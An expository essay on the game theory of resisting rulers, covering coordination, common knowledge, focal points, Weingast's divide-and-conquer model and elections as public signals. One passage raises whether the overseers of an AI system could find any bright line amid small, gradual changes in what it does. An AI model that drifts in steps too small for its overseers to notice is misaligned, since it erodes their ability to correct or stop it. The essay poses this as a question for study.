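# Bright lines and the coordination of resistance to rulers

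## Why people who dislike an abuse may still not resist it

Unpopular rulers often last for decades, and political economists have long asked why people put up with them. A ruler depends on soldiers, officials and taxpayers to obey him, and few governments could survive if most of these people refused on the same day. As the psychologist Steven Pinker said in an interview with Social Science Space, "no regime has the firepower to intimidate every last citizen."

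One school in the field attributes much of this inaction to people's expectations of each other. A person may be willing to resist alongside many others but not alone, and she cannot be sure what the others will do. On this account, a ruler holds back from a transgression (an act that oversteps a limit on his power at the expense of some or all of the people) when he expects people to resist it together. The political scientist Barry Weingast formalised this idea in a 1997 model. The school adds that people need a clear line they all recognise if they are to expect each other to resist.

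### Two reasons for staying at home

A successful march against a new tax that almost everyone hates would end the tax for everybody, including those who stayed home. One more marcher barely changes the odds of success, but each marcher loses a day's pay and risks a beating. So a person can want the march to succeed and still prefer that others do the marching, which is known as the free-rider problem.

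In a coordination problem, each person wants to act only if enough others act too. A woman who would gladly march in a crowd of fifty thousand might think it madness to march in a crowd of six. She hesitates because she doesn't know what the others will do, not because she wants to leave the work to them.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms (2009), in *Evolution and the Social Contract*, illustrates the difference with two men in a rowing boat. If they sit one behind the other, each with his own pair of oars, either man can get the boat across alone, so a tired man may be tempted to let the other do it. If they sit side by side with one oar each, the boat goes in circles when only one man rows, so neither can get across by leaving the rowing to the other.

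Game theorists call the one-oar case a stag hunt, after a story in Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a deer only if everyone stays at his post, but any of them could catch a passing hare alone. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms 2001) assigns payoffs to the choices in the story and compares it with the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of the temptation to free-ride. The table gives your payoff in each game.

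| Your choice | Your partner cooperates | Your partner does not |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate | 3 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: defect | 4 | 2 |
| Stag hunt: hunt the stag | 4 | 0 |
| Stag hunt: hunt a hare | 3 | 3 |

In the prisoner's dilemma you do better by defecting whatever your partner does, but in the stag hunt your best choice depends on what your partner does. The stag hunt has two equilibria, outcomes in which neither player could gain by changing only his own choice. In one, both hunt the stag, and in the other, both hunt hares. Both players do better with the stag, which is worth 4 to each if they hunt it together and 0 to a player who hunts it alone. A hare is worth 3 either way, so you should hunt the stag only if you think the chance that your partner will too is above 0.75. A hunter who thinks the odds are even expects 2 from the stag and takes the hare. Two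 such hunters both end up with hares, although each would have preferred the stag and neither wanted to cheat the other.

Coordination gets harder as more people are needed. David Hume remarked that two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow but a thousand people cannot, and Skyrms reads this as a stag hunt in which each extra participant multiplies the problem of trust. Suppose the job needs all thousand people. If one is ready to turn up and each of the other 999 independently has a 99% chance of doing so, the chance that they all do is about 1 in 23,000. Resistance to a ruler seldom needs everyone, but it usually needs many people who have never met.

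Real resistance involves both free-riding and coordination, and repetition can turn the first problem into the second. Skyrms takes the prisoner's dilemma in the table and supposes that after each round there is a 60% chance of another. Some players always defect. Others follow a trigger strategy: they cooperate until someone defects, then always defect. Two trigger players can expect 7.5 each in total, and two constant defectors 5 each. When a trigger player meets a constant defector, the trigger player can expect 4 and the defector 7. Each strategy is now the best reply to itself, which makes the repeated game a stag hunt. The trigger strategy does better if the chance of meeting another trigger player is above two thirds. If another round is less likely than not, future rounds count for too little and the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. People who leave their neighbours to face the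 police alone today can expect the same treatment next time, so even a would-be free rider may have reason to ask what everyone else will do.

### Which problem do protesters face?

Expecting a high turnout makes a free rider less likely to march, but it makes someone with a coordination problem more likely to. Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, tested this on more than 1,200 university students before an annual pro-democracy march in Hong Kong. They asked the students how many classmates they expected to march, and the day before the march they told a random subset how many classmates actually planned to. Students marched less if they learned that they had guessed too low, and more if they learned that they had guessed too high. This fits free riding and contradicts the assumption in many recent models of protest that people are more willing to march when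 they expect others to.

The result is a problem for the coordination school, though how serious depends on the kind of protest. Cantoni and colleagues attribute it partly to the setting, a long-running movement under a government that still protected rights of association. They expect coordination to matter more in one-shot protests that end with a dictator falling or the movement being crushed. Their experiment did not test this, but if they are right, the theory should fit an attempted coup better than it fits the case many people now worry about, an elected leader who weakens the courts year by year while protest remains legal.

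Other evidence suggests that people do coordinate, at least with those they know. González (2020), in *Collective action in networks*, used attendance records for about 500,000 Chilean high-school students to test whether students were more likely to skip school on a national protest day in June 2011 when their past and present classmates did. Classmates' absence had no visible effect on a student's decision until about half of them were missing. Beyond that point the effect was clear, and when all of them were absent, her chance of skipping rose by about 20 percentage points. Skipping school is a loose measure of protest (González estimates that only 22% of the absent students in Santiago joined the main rally), and he thinks that conformity explains the pattern better than information does. In Hong Kong itself, *Persistent Political Engagement* (Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues, 2020) found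 that an incentive to attend one march raised attendance at later ones only when enough of a student's social network had received it too. Perhaps people see less need to attend when they expect many strangers to, but are more willing to when they expect their friends to.

### A worked example

Suppose a citizen gains 3 if she joins a protest that succeeds, loses 2 if she joins one that fails, and gets 0 if she stays home. The 3 counts only what she gains by taking part, since she would enjoy the end of the abuse whether or not she joined. This private gain might be pride or better standing under the next government. Without it, the free-rider problem would return.

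Write *p* for the chance, as she sees it, that enough others join for the protest to succeed. Joining is then worth

3*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 2,

which is zero or more when *p* is at least 0.4. In general, with a gain *B* from success and a loss *C* from failure, she needs *p* to be at least *C*/(*B* + *C*). If the government replaces fines with prison and the loss goes from 2 to 12, the threshold goes from 0.4 to 0.8. (The threshold is a probability of success. It doesn't mean that 40% of the population must march.)

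Suppose that every citizen has these payoffs and detests the abuse, but each puts *p* at 0.3. Joining is then worth −0.5, so they all stay at home, and the empty square seems to confirm their estimate. If they had all started from 0.5, joining would have been worth +0.5, so they would all have gone, and the full square would have confirmed that estimate too. These outcomes are the two equilibria of the stag hunt, with the same people and the same grievance in both. An outsider who sees the empty square might conclude that the citizens accept the abuse, and each citizen might conclude the same about the others. Psychologists call this mistake among the citizens pluralistic ignorance. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, give the example of a regime that nobody supports but everyone believes everyone else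 supports.

The example keeps the loss fixed, but in practice the loss often shrinks as the crowd grows. Little, Tucker and LaGatta (2013), in *Elections, Protest, and Alternation of Power*, build this into their model of protest and mention reports that the Assad regime in Syria ordered snipers to shoot ten participants per protest. That is one person in ten in a crowd of a hundred, but one in a thousand in a crowd of ten thousand. A larger expected crowd therefore makes protest both safer to attend and more likely to succeed.

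### Common knowledge

For *p* to rise from 0.3 to 0.5, people need information about each other as well as about the ruler's misdeeds. If everyone already knows about the misdeeds, more information about them may have no effect.

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student in a class has heard that the instructor will be late, but each thinks she is the only one who has. Then one of them says it aloud. Nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but now everyone knows that everyone knows, everyone knows that too, and so on without end. Philosophers and game theorists call this common knowledge. De Freitas and colleagues describe the opposite condition, in which the residents of an apartment building each watch an act of vandalism through a crack in the drapes but can't count on the others having seen it.

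People seem more willing to risk cooperating when information is common knowledge than when each person holds it privately. In *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014) offered participants a certain profit for working alone or a higher one for working with a partner, which paid only if the partner also chose it. More people took the risk when a loudspeaker announced the payoffs to both than when a messenger told them or when each learned privately. FORRT's public catalogue of replications records a 2019 repeat with 247 people. The share choosing to work together rose from 39% at the lowest level of shared knowledge to 43%, then 55%, and then 70% with common knowledge, which still left 30% working alone. Nobody in these experiments risked arrest, so the percentages don't show how many people would protest a public outrage.

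De Freitas and colleagues propose that people infer common knowledge from noticing that an event happened in the open, without working through an infinite chain of "she knows that he knows." In their second study, participants watched cartoons of two security guards who see a coffee spill. When the guards stood in plain view of each other, 89.5% of participants agreed that an 18-layer chain of mutual knowledge was justified, compared with 17.5% when each guard watched from behind a bookshelf. The samples were small, with about 60 people in each of two studies. Participants also sometimes inferred common knowledge where there was none. In politics, someone who makes that error may turn up to a protest and find no one else there.

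An event that everyone sees, and knows the others see, is a public signal. A cancelled election is one, and a secret arrest isn't.

### Focal points

Publicity alone is not enough. Even when a scandal is on every front page, readers may not know whether others will march over this one or wait for the next. People who cannot confer need some other way to reach the same decision about when to act.

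The economist Thomas Schelling studied this with a puzzle in which you must meet a stranger in New York tomorrow, but you have not agreed on a time or place. Any spot would do if both of you chose it. According to the American Economic Association, many of his students chose noon under the clock at Grand Central Station. Schelling called such a solution a focal point, an option that stands out, so that people who cannot confer expect each other to choose it. Grand Central works if each person thinks the other will think of going there, even if it is not a pleasant place to wait.

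Which option stands out depends on the people choosing. In *Thomas Schelling*, an interview with Steelman (2005), Schelling explained that he first asked his question about where to meet in New York in the 1950s, largely to Yale students. Most male and female students in New England then attended separate colleges, and couples met in New York. Every train went to Grand Central, so they met at the information desk there. When he asked students the same question decades later, they almost never gave that answer. He also recalled a road trip on which he and two friends each worked out, without discussing it, where to meet if they lost one another in a strange city. One of their requirements was that every city should have exactly one such place, and all three chose the main post office.

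Both points apply to resistance. People can coordinate around a limit on a ruler only if their experience makes that limit obvious to them, and they can do so more easily if there are no similar limits they might choose instead. The rule that an election takes place on the date fixed by law sets a single limit. If the rule is that the president must not abuse his emergency powers, there are dozens of possible limits, because each citizen can draw the line at a different decree.

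### Bright lines and small steps

Suppose the citizens who put *p* at 0.3 see the ruler cancel the election on live television. They detest him no more than before, and their payoffs are still 3, −2 and 0. But each of them knows that the others have seen it too, and believes that the others regard a cancelled election as the moment to act. If that raises *p* to 0.5, joining is worth +0.5 instead of −0.5, so they join.

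A bright line is a limit clear enough that people agree both that it matters and whether someone has crossed it. Both kinds of agreement are necessary. People who agree that judges should be independent may still disagree about whether a new retirement age for judges is an attack on that independence. They may also agree that the government has missed a filing deadline and not care. Hadfield and Weingast (2014) argue similarly in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* that, for law in general, citizens who do the punishing themselves need a shared scheme for deciding what deserves punishment.

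If the ruler can foresee all this, he may never cancel the election. A limit is self-enforcing when a ruler keeps it because breaking it would leave him worse off, even with no court or foreign army to enforce it. Here, he holds back because he expects mass protest. This makes the theory hard to test, because where such a limit works best there is no breach or protest to observe, and a ruler who holds back from fear looks the same as one who never wanted to cross the line.

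A ruler who wants more power can try to avoid doing anything that would lift *p* past the threshold. Executive aggrandizement is the weakening of checks on an elected leader by that leader, usually by legal means such as changing how judges are appointed or who sits on the electoral commission. Incrementalism means reaching a large change in power through many steps, each too small or too ambiguous to provoke resistance. The two often go together, but an elected leader could weaken the checks on himself in a single dramatic law, and an unelected ruler can work in small steps. A lack of bright lines is one explanation for why incrementalism works. Competing explanations include that people accept the breach because they like what the leader offers, or that they cannot recognise it as a breach.

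This leaves open whether bright lines restrain rulers outside models in which everyone calculates correctly, and whether rulers succeed by small steps because such lines are absent. A newer question is whether the overseers of an AI system that acts with delegated authority would have any line that all of them could see the system cross. These overseers, the people and bodies entitled to check, correct or stop the system, may also have to act together, and may also face a long series of small changes in what it does.

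## Weingast's model: rulers stop where citizens would act together

A constitution, often described as a contract between a government and its citizens, is harder to enforce than an ordinary contract. If a builder takes your money and never builds the house, you can sue him, and if he ignores the court, the police will deal with him. If a president ignores the constitution, the police may well be working for him. You could set up another body to police the president, but then someone would have to police that body too.

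The political theorist Russell Hardin argued in *Why a Constitution?* (1989) that a constitution is more like the rule about which side of the road to drive on than like a contract. British drivers keep to the left mainly because they expect everyone else to, and anyone who drove on the right would soon crash. Similarly, once people expect each other to follow a constitution, nobody can easily organise a switch to a different one. The political scientist Peter Ordeshook made a similar case in *Constitutional Stability* (1992), where he treats a constitution as a way for a society to coordinate on one of many possible outcomes.

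The comparison with driving leaves out the ruler. No driver gains from a crash, but a president may gain a great deal from breaking the constitution, and he may be able to pay some citizens to let him. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, analysed a game with both of these features to find out when respecting a limit would be in a ruler's own interest. He had already used the game in *The Economic Role of Political Institutions* (1995), an article about how states with the power to confiscate wealth come to leave markets alone.

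### A single round

The players are a ruler and two groups of citizens, A and B. The ruler moves first. He can leave both groups alone, abuse both, or abuse one and share the proceeds with the other. Both groups see what he has done, and each then decides whether to acquiesce or challenge him, without knowing the other's choice. A challenge succeeds only if both groups join it.

*Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui 2012) assigns payoffs to the game. If the ruler leaves everyone alone, he gets 6 and each group gets 8. A group he abuses loses 6, of which he gains 3 and the other 3 is lost. When he abuses only one group, he passes 1 of his 3 to the other group. A group that challenges him loses 1 whether or not the challenge succeeds. A successful challenge undoes the abuse and leaves the ruler with 0. Each cell below gives the ruler's payoff,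 then A's, then B's.

| The ruler's choice | Nobody challenges | Only A challenges | Only B challenges | Both challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave both alone | 6, 8, 8 | 6, 7, 8 | 6, 8, 7 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Abuse both | 12, 2, 2 | 12, 1, 2 | 12, 2, 1 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Abuse A and pay B | 8, 2, 9 | 8, 1, 9 | 8, 2, 8 | 0, 7, 7 |

(Abusing B and paying A gives the mirror image of the last row.)

Suppose the ruler abuses both groups. Each group gets 7 if both challenge him, 2 if neither does, and 1 if it challenges alone. This is a stag hunt with two equilibria, one where both groups resist and one where neither does. If *p* is the chance that the other group will join in, challenging has an expected payoff of 7*p* + (1 − *p*), which exceeds 2 when *p* is above one in six. The threshold was 75% in Skyrms's version of the stag hunt. It is much lower here because a group loses only 1 by challenging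 alone and gains 5 if the other group joins in. A ruler who abuses both groups at once therefore takes a serious risk, since he gets 12 if they fail to coordinate and 0 if they succeed.

### Divide and conquer

The ruler has a safer option, which is to harm one group and share the proceeds with another so that the second will not join in resistance. Suppose he abuses A and shares the proceeds with B. B gets 9 if it stays quiet, whatever A does. If B challenges him, it gets 8 when A stays quiet and 7 when A joins in, so B stays quiet. A expects this, and challenging alone would leave it with 1 instead of 2, so A stays quiet too. This divide-and-conquer strategy gives the ruler 8 without risk, compared with the 6 he would get by abusing neither group.

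The remedies for a coordination problem don't help A here. Even if everyone knows about the abuse, and knows that everyone else knows, B will still keep the money. B could promise to support A, but A would have no reason to believe the promise, because B does better by breaking it.

A single round has three equilibria, leaving aside those in which players choose at random. In one, the ruler abuses both groups, and in the other two he abuses only A or only B. Nobody resists in any of them. He never leaves both groups alone, because divide and conquer always gives him a higher payoff. Abusing both groups gives him 12 if nobody resists and 0 if both groups do, while abusing one gives him 8. He therefore prefers a single victim if he thinks the chance that both groups would resist being abused together is above one in three. Society as a whole loses from either kind of abuse, since the three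 players' payoffs total 22 when he abuses neither group, 19 when he abuses one, and 16 when he abuses both.

Weingast's model can explain bad government without assuming that the public is confused or apathetic. Cason and Mui mention Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, who used divide and conquer to explain how Mobutu, the longtime ruler of the Congo, could pursue ruinous policies without an effective challenge.

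### Why playing again can protect both groups

Rulers and citizens usually deal with each other repeatedly. In Weingast's repeated game, groups of citizens can decide whether to help each other based on what happened earlier.

Weingast supposes that the two groups follow trigger strategies. Each group challenges every abuse, including abuse of the other group, until the other group lets one pass, and then never challenges again. The ruler leaves both groups alone as long as neither has acquiesced to an abuse. Once either has, he abuses both permanently.

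Now the ruler abuses A and offers B its usual share. If B stays quiet, it gets 9 this round. But A will never again come to B's aid, so the ruler can safely abuse both groups, and B gets 2 in every later round. If B challenges, it gets 7 this round and 8 in every later one. Challenging therefore leaves B 2 worse off this round (it loses 1 by challenging and 1 by turning down the ruler's offer) and 6 better off in every later round.

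The choice depends on how much B cares about the future. The discount factor, written δ, is what a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth today. Someone who cares about next year as much as this year has a δ of 1, and someone who cares only about today has a δ of 0. A saving of 6 in every later round is worth 6δ + 6δ² + 6δ³ and so on, which adds up to 6δ/(1 − δ). B is willing to challenge if

6δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 1/4.

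B is indifferent between its two choices when the discount factor is exactly 1/4, so Cason and Mui give the condition as a discount factor above 1/4. A has a stronger incentive to challenge, because it gains 5 immediately by joining a challenge that B supports. The ruler can foresee that any abuse would get him 0 for the round, so he leaves both groups alone and takes 6. The limit on him is therefore self-enforcing.

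B defends A because this is the only way to keep A willing to defend B. B has this reason even if the two groups loathe each other and B thinks A deserves its mistreatment.

The low threshold of 1/4 comes from payoffs that Cason and Mui chose for illustration. If challenging the ruler lowers B's payoff by *c* and the ruler's bribe is *s*, B needs δ to be at least (*c* + *s*)/(*c* + *s* + 6). If the ruler answers challenges with prison, and *c* rises from 1 to 10, the threshold rises to about 0.65. Bigger bribes have less effect because the ruler takes only 3 from A and would never pay B more than that. A bribe of 3 raises the threshold only to 0.4. A ruler who could seize A's wealth without wasting half of it could pay up to 6, which would raise the threshold to about 0.54. Wealth that is easy to seize intact, such as a mine, may therefore be harder to protect than a business that collapses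 when its owner loses it.

The threat never to forgive is a more doubtful feature of the repeated game than its numbers are. Suppose B takes the bribe once and later regrets it. Under the trigger strategies, A must abandon B for good, even though the ruler then abuses both groups and each would gain from reconciling. But if B expects A to forgive it eventually, B can take the bribe this year and count on A's help next year. To deter this, the groups must be unforgiving enough that desertion leaves the deserter worse off, even when forgiveness would benefit both.

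The model also has only two groups, and a challenge needs both, so neither can free-ride the way almost any single citizen of a real country could. De Figueiredo and Weingast (1997), in *Self-Enforcing Federalism*, show how the number of players matters in a related game, where the states of a federation contribute to a shared good such as defence. Each contribution costs the giver 1 and produces a benefit worth more than 1, which all the states share equally. The states follow trigger strategies. If each contribution produces 2 and the discount factor is 0.4, at most six states can sustain cooperation. With a seventh, each would do better by shirking. Above a discount factor of 0.5 the limit disappears, but cooperation gets harder again if the states cannot see who shirked.

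Citizens often can't see which of their neighbours stayed at home, so Weingast's A and B make most sense as organised bodies, such as parties, churches or trade unions, that can already get their own members to turn out. His model then explains when one such body will stand up for another, but not how strangers form one.

### Why the groups need a constitution

Even very patient groups may end up with a ruler who abuses them. Suppose everyone expects the ruler to abuse A in every round, whatever happens, and expects the groups to challenge him only if he attacks both. B then gets 9 in every round. If B challenged, it would get 8 this round and 9 afterwards, so it has no reason to challenge, however much it values the future. A cannot stop the ruler alone. Cason and Mui point out that this permanent abuse of A is also an equilibrium of the repeated game. So is permanent abuse of both groups,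 in which each stays quiet because the other does.

B has the same payoffs and the same patience in all of these equilibria, but different expectations about what will happen if it stays quiet. B defends A if it thinks the ruler will target B next, and takes the money if it thinks he will stop at A. Weingast's hopeful result therefore depends on B believing that it will be next, which B may not believe and a ruler has every reason to discourage.

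According to the folk theorem in game theory, sufficiently patient players in an endlessly repeated game can sustain almost any outcome that gives each player more than the minimum the others could force on that player. De Figueiredo and Weingast find the same in their model of a federation, where any division of the gains from cooperation between the central government and the states is an equilibrium as long as everyone expects departures from it to be punished. The states want to keep most of the gains, so they need to agree on which conduct by the centre they will punish. De Figueiredo and Weingast argue that a constitution can establish this agreement.

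Citizens find such agreement harder when they differ. Weingast describes the policing of rights as a coordination problem "with asymmetries difficult to resolve in a decentralized manner." Suppose A is a class of merchants who most want to stop taxes that no parliament has approved, and B is a religious minority that most wants to stop the closure of its chapels. Both would gain from a shared list of forbidden acts, but each would draw up a different list, and neither is the obvious choice.

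The trigger strategies make disagreement even more dangerous. Suppose the ruler introduces a new levy that the merchants consider an abuse and the minority considers ordinary policy. The merchants protest alone and lose. They think the minority has deserted them, so they never help it again. An honest difference of opinion has ended the alliance, just as a bribe would have. This can't happen in the model, because both groups see exactly what the ruler did and whether it was a transgression. Outside the model, people need bright lines to get close to that certainty.

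Weingast thinks that someone usually has to construct the agreement on such lines, rather than wait for citizens to find them by trial and error. The agreement can be a constitution or an elite pact, in which the leaders of rival groups settle what none of them will tolerate from a ruler. Each party must think itself better off inside the pact than outside it, and must be willing to defend the clauses that protect the others. When citizens disagree about the limits or won't defend them, Weingast writes, a ruler can break them and "retain sufficient support to survive." Carey, Helmke and colleagues, in *Searching for Bright Lines in the Trump Presidency*, add that the people who recognise the breach must include third parties who have lost nothing by it, and perhaps the victims' political rivals.

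The people who need to coordinate may also be the ruler's own staff. Dragu and Polborn (2013) apply similar reasoning in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law* to administrators whose superiors tell them to carry out abuses. An official who refuses alone may lose her job, but refusing is safer if a well-known human rights law leads her to expect her colleagues to refuse too. The ruler may then find it hard to buy off one group of citizens with money taken from the other, because officials will not collect it.

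### England in 1688

Weingast's main historical case is the Glorious Revolution, in which the English replaced King James II with his daughter Mary and her Dutch husband, William of Orange. In a 1989 paper, Douglass North and Weingast argued that rulers under financial pressure rarely keep their promises unless rules force them to. They credited the revolution with creating such rules by giving Parliament a central role alongside the Crown and making the judiciary independent. This left open why later kings would respect Parliament and the judges, and Weingast's 1997 model partly answers that question.

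England in the 1680s had two rival parties. The Whigs had tried to keep James, a Catholic, from inheriting the throne, and the Tories had defended his right to it. James's brother, Charles II, defeated the Whigs in 1681 and then set out to destroy their political base. He used the courts to take away the charters of towns where the Whigs were strong, including London, and new charters gave him more say over who held local office. The Tories mostly went along with this and took many of the offices, so in Weingast's terms Charles was abusing one group while rewarding another.

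James came to the throne in 1685 with Tory support and then turned on the Tories as well. He set aside laws that kept Catholics out of public office, removed Tory officials who would not cooperate, and prosecuted seven bishops of the Church of England. In June 1688 seven leading men from both parties invited William to intervene. He landed in November, some of James's senior officers defected to him, and James fled to France. James had moved from abusing one group to abusing both, and the result roughly matched the table's outcome for a ruler whom both groups challenge.

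The story fits the single-round game better than the trigger strategies. The Tories had stood by while Charles attacked the Whigs, so Whigs following a trigger strategy would have refused to help the Tories against James. Instead, the Whigs joined them and helped bring James down. But a party that can expect such forgiveness has less to fear from taking the next king's bribe.

In Weingast's account, the lasting change came with the settlement that followed. In February 1689 the assembly that offered William and Mary the crown had the Declaration of Rights read to them. It listed things a monarch could not lawfully do, such as suspending laws, raising taxes or keeping an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. The two parties had long disagreed about the limits of royal power, but now they had one list that both had helped to make, and each could expect the other to recognise a breach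 of it. Weingast reads the settlement as an elite pact that showed the Crown which acts would unite its opponents.

Some items on the list made better lines than others. Parliament has either voted for a tax or it hasn't, and a merchant can find out which. The Declaration also held that elections to Parliament ought to be free, but people could easily disagree about how much pressure a king's ministers were allowed to put on voters.

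Scholars have traditionally seen the revolution as a major step toward constitutional government (Desierto and Koyama 2026), but historians dispute why it was important. The historian Pincus and the political economist Robinson agree with North and Weingast that it transformed English institutions. However, they attribute the change to a shift in who actually held power and to the rise of party politics, and they think the rewriting of formal rules mattered much less.

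This objection is a bigger problem for the 1989 paper than for the 1997 model, which also holds that written rules are useless unless people have reason to back them. But it does weaken the case that the Declaration made the difference. William could not pay for his war with France without Parliament, which deliberately denied him the generous lifetime revenue that James had enjoyed. A king who needs Parliament's money every year will tend to respect Parliament whether or not Whigs and Tories agree on a list. Lenders were also slow to treat the Crown as a safe borrower. The economists Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found that interest rates on British government debt stayed high for about four decades after the revolution, partly because of frequent wars.

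William also brought an army of about 15,000 men. A self-enforcing limit is supposed to hold without outside help, but the English who resisted James had a great deal of it. The events of 1688 are decent evidence that a ruler who attacks two rival groups can drive them together, but weaker evidence that the groups could have stopped him by themselves, or that their agreement on a list of rights restrained later kings.

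### When the ruler punishes the group that breaks ranks

In Weingast's repeated game, the groups remember who supported whom. Cason and Mui object that the ruler also remembers and can use this against the groups.

The ruler's plan is to begin by abusing A and paying B. If B stays quiet, he continues this permanently. If B challenges him, he switches in the next round to abusing B and paying A. If A then takes the payment, B remains the victim from that point on. He stops all abuse only if A also turns down the money and challenges him.

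A group that cares only about its own payoff will never challenge this ruler on the other's behalf. If B challenges, it gets at most 7 in the first round, 7 in the second (when it is the victim and A challenges in return), and 8 from then on. If B stays quiet, it gets 9 every round, so no discount factor is high enough to make challenging worthwhile. B was willing to challenge in Weingast's equilibrium because the ruler would target B if it stayed quiet, whereas this ruler targets B if it resists.

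Resistance then has to come from people who care about more than their own payoffs. Cason and Mui suppose that some citizens dislike the ruler's abuse enough to give up money to stop it, even when they profit from the abuse. If B is probably such a citizen, divide and conquer becomes a stag hunt again, in which A and B may or may not resist together. But neither knows whether the other is such a citizen.

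A simplified version of their model illustrates the risk. Suppose that profiting from A's misery bothers B as much as losing 2 each round, so that staying quiet is worth 7 to B instead of 9, and that the discount factor is 0.9, far above 1/4. Staying quiet for good is then worth 70 in total. If B challenges with A's support and A later returns the favour, B's payoffs are worth about 78. If A takes the money instead, B gets 7 in the first round, 1 in the second (when it challenges alone) and 2 from then on, worth about 24. So even though B is patient and already sympathises with A, it should challenge only if it thinks there is at least an 85% chance that A will return the favour.

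Weingast's equilibrium remains possible despite this objection. Cason and Mui find that his trigger strategies still form an equilibrium when some citizens care about abuse and nobody knows which ones. They add a rival equilibrium in which the ruler's threats shape what people expect. The ruler has some advantages in shaping expectations, because he is one person, moves first, and can tell B quite credibly that it will be safe as long as it stays out of A's troubles. (In Cason and Mui's laboratory version of the game, leaders tended to go after beneficiaries who had challenged them.) For a constitution to counter that assurance, B must believe that a ruler who gets away with abusing A will be a danger to B.

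In Weingast's equilibrium, the ruler never abuses anyone because he knows citizens would resist together, whereas in Cason and Mui's, he abuses someone at the start and stops only if both groups prove, by accepting a loss, that they will defend each other. A country with a history of failed abuses might therefore have a more reliable limit on its rulers than its constitution alone would suggest, since each group has seen the other turn down a bribe.

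Talking in private could give the groups an easier way to learn about each other. When B cares only about its own payoff, its promise to help A is worthless, as in the single-round game. But if some citizens do care about others, Cason and Mui show that a private message before each decision can carry information. A selfish B gains nothing by pretending that it will challenge the ruler, so A can take a promise of support seriously and avoid a hopeless protest when no promise comes. This is only safe if the ruler can't read the messages, because otherwise he can use them to pick his next victim. Cason and Mui conclude that rulers have a reason to make their subjects' conversations visible, and they mention a then-new rule requiring Chinese microblog users to register under their real names.

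## How elections, constitutions and councils make a breach public

In Weingast's game, both groups of citizens see what the ruler has done and to whom, but real citizens usually know much less. A farmer knows that her subsidy never arrived, but she may not know whether the ruler stole the money or the budget ran out, or whether other farmers got theirs. Millions of people can each have such a grievance without a shared event to organize around.

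### Why a threat of revolt still needs elections

A common explanation for fair elections is that the public would revolt if the ruler refused to hold them. In *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, Fearon (2006) argues that earlier theories had no good explanation for why the same threat couldn't make the ruler govern well without elections. In Adam Przeworski's theory, rival parties accept elections because each expects to win sometimes, but tossing a coin would share out power just as well. In Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's, the rich concede elections so that the voter with the middle income can set taxes, but a dictator with that income would set the same taxes.

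Fearon's answer comes from a series of games in which a ruler divides a fixed sum between himself and the citizens each round. Protesting lowers a citizen's payoff, and the ruler loses power if enough citizens protest.

Suppose there are 90 citizens, the sum is 100 and the discount factor is 0.9. If everyone can see what everyone else received, the citizens don't need elections to make the ruler pay each of them 1 and keep only 10. They can't push him below 10, even with elections, because 10 in every round is worth 100 in total, and he could get 100 by taking everything once and then losing office. The citizens use something like Weingast's trigger strategies, so each defends the others to protect her own future income. That income is worth 9 to her, so she will protest if she loses no more than 9 by doing so.

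Now suppose that each citizen sees only her own payment, and that a protest goes unnoticed unless several people join it. The ruler can stop paying one citizen and keep her share at no risk, because only she knows and nobody will notice if she protests alone. He could do this to any of the 90, and Fearon finds that in every peaceful equilibrium all of them get nothing.

The threat would work again if the whole country could see each lone protester and treated her protest as an alarm. Fearon thinks it implausible that any one person could reliably set off a revolution. A few organised groups could, since a trade union's protest is hard to miss. But such groups might equally be generals and industrialists who watch the ruler for their own benefit.

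An election solves the problem for a large and scattered public. Each citizen votes for the ruler if she received her payment of 1 and against him if she didn't, so the count turns 90 private observations into one public number. The citizens revolt only if the ruler fails to hold the vote on the expected date, or loses and stays in office, and everyone can see if he does either. They then do as well as they would if every payment were public. Fearon's solution to the puzzle is that people threaten to revolt over a missing election and use the election to punish bad government, because they can't credibly threaten to revolt over bad government when each of them sees only a small part of it.

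Elections help even a citizen who could depose the ruler by herself, if she can't tell theft from bad luck. In an example with the same sum and discount factor, her payment goes astray one time in ten even when the ruler is honest, and a revolt costs her 50. Without elections, she has to revolt whenever the money doesn't arrive, because a ruler who expected her to accept excuses would steal and blame bad luck. By Fearon's formulas she averages about 68 a round, compared with 81 if she could see what the ruler did. If she can vote him out instead, and he expects a revolt if he stays, he leaves quietly and she averages about 73. The election saves her only the cost of the revolts. Honest rulers still lose office through bad luck, so to keep them honest she must still let them keep more than if she could see what they did.

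### When the result matters more than the rule

Fearon assumes that citizens will settle on the equilibrium in which they enforce the electoral rules. Little and colleagues ask when citizens can do so. In their model, an election has no legal force, and the result is only a noisy public measure of the leader's popularity. Each unhappy citizen learns from a bad result that many others are unhappy too, so she expects a bigger protest and is more willing to join it. The leader sees the same result and steps down if he prefers that to facing the protest he expects.

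A simplified version shows the role of the legal rule. Suppose the leader will leave if he expects more than half of all potential protesters to turn out. Some will protest whatever the others do, some never will, and the rest will join only if at least half of the whole group does.

| Leader's share of the vote | Protest regardless | Join if at least half do | Never protest | Possible turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
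| 30% | 60% | 30% | 10% | 90% |
| 48% | 20% | 60% | 20% | 20% or 80% |
| 52% | 15% | 60% | 25% | 15% or 75% |
| 70% | 5% | 30% | 65% | 5% |

A leader who wins 30% of the vote has to go, and one who wins 70% can stay, whatever the legal threshold. Between those results, people will march if they expect a large protest and stay at home if they expect a small one. If the law requires a president to win half the votes, they can march when he wins 48% and stay at home when he wins 52%, even though public opinion is nearly the same in both cases. The legal rule serves as a focal point. A rule that required 45% could work too, if everyone expected everyone else to follow it.

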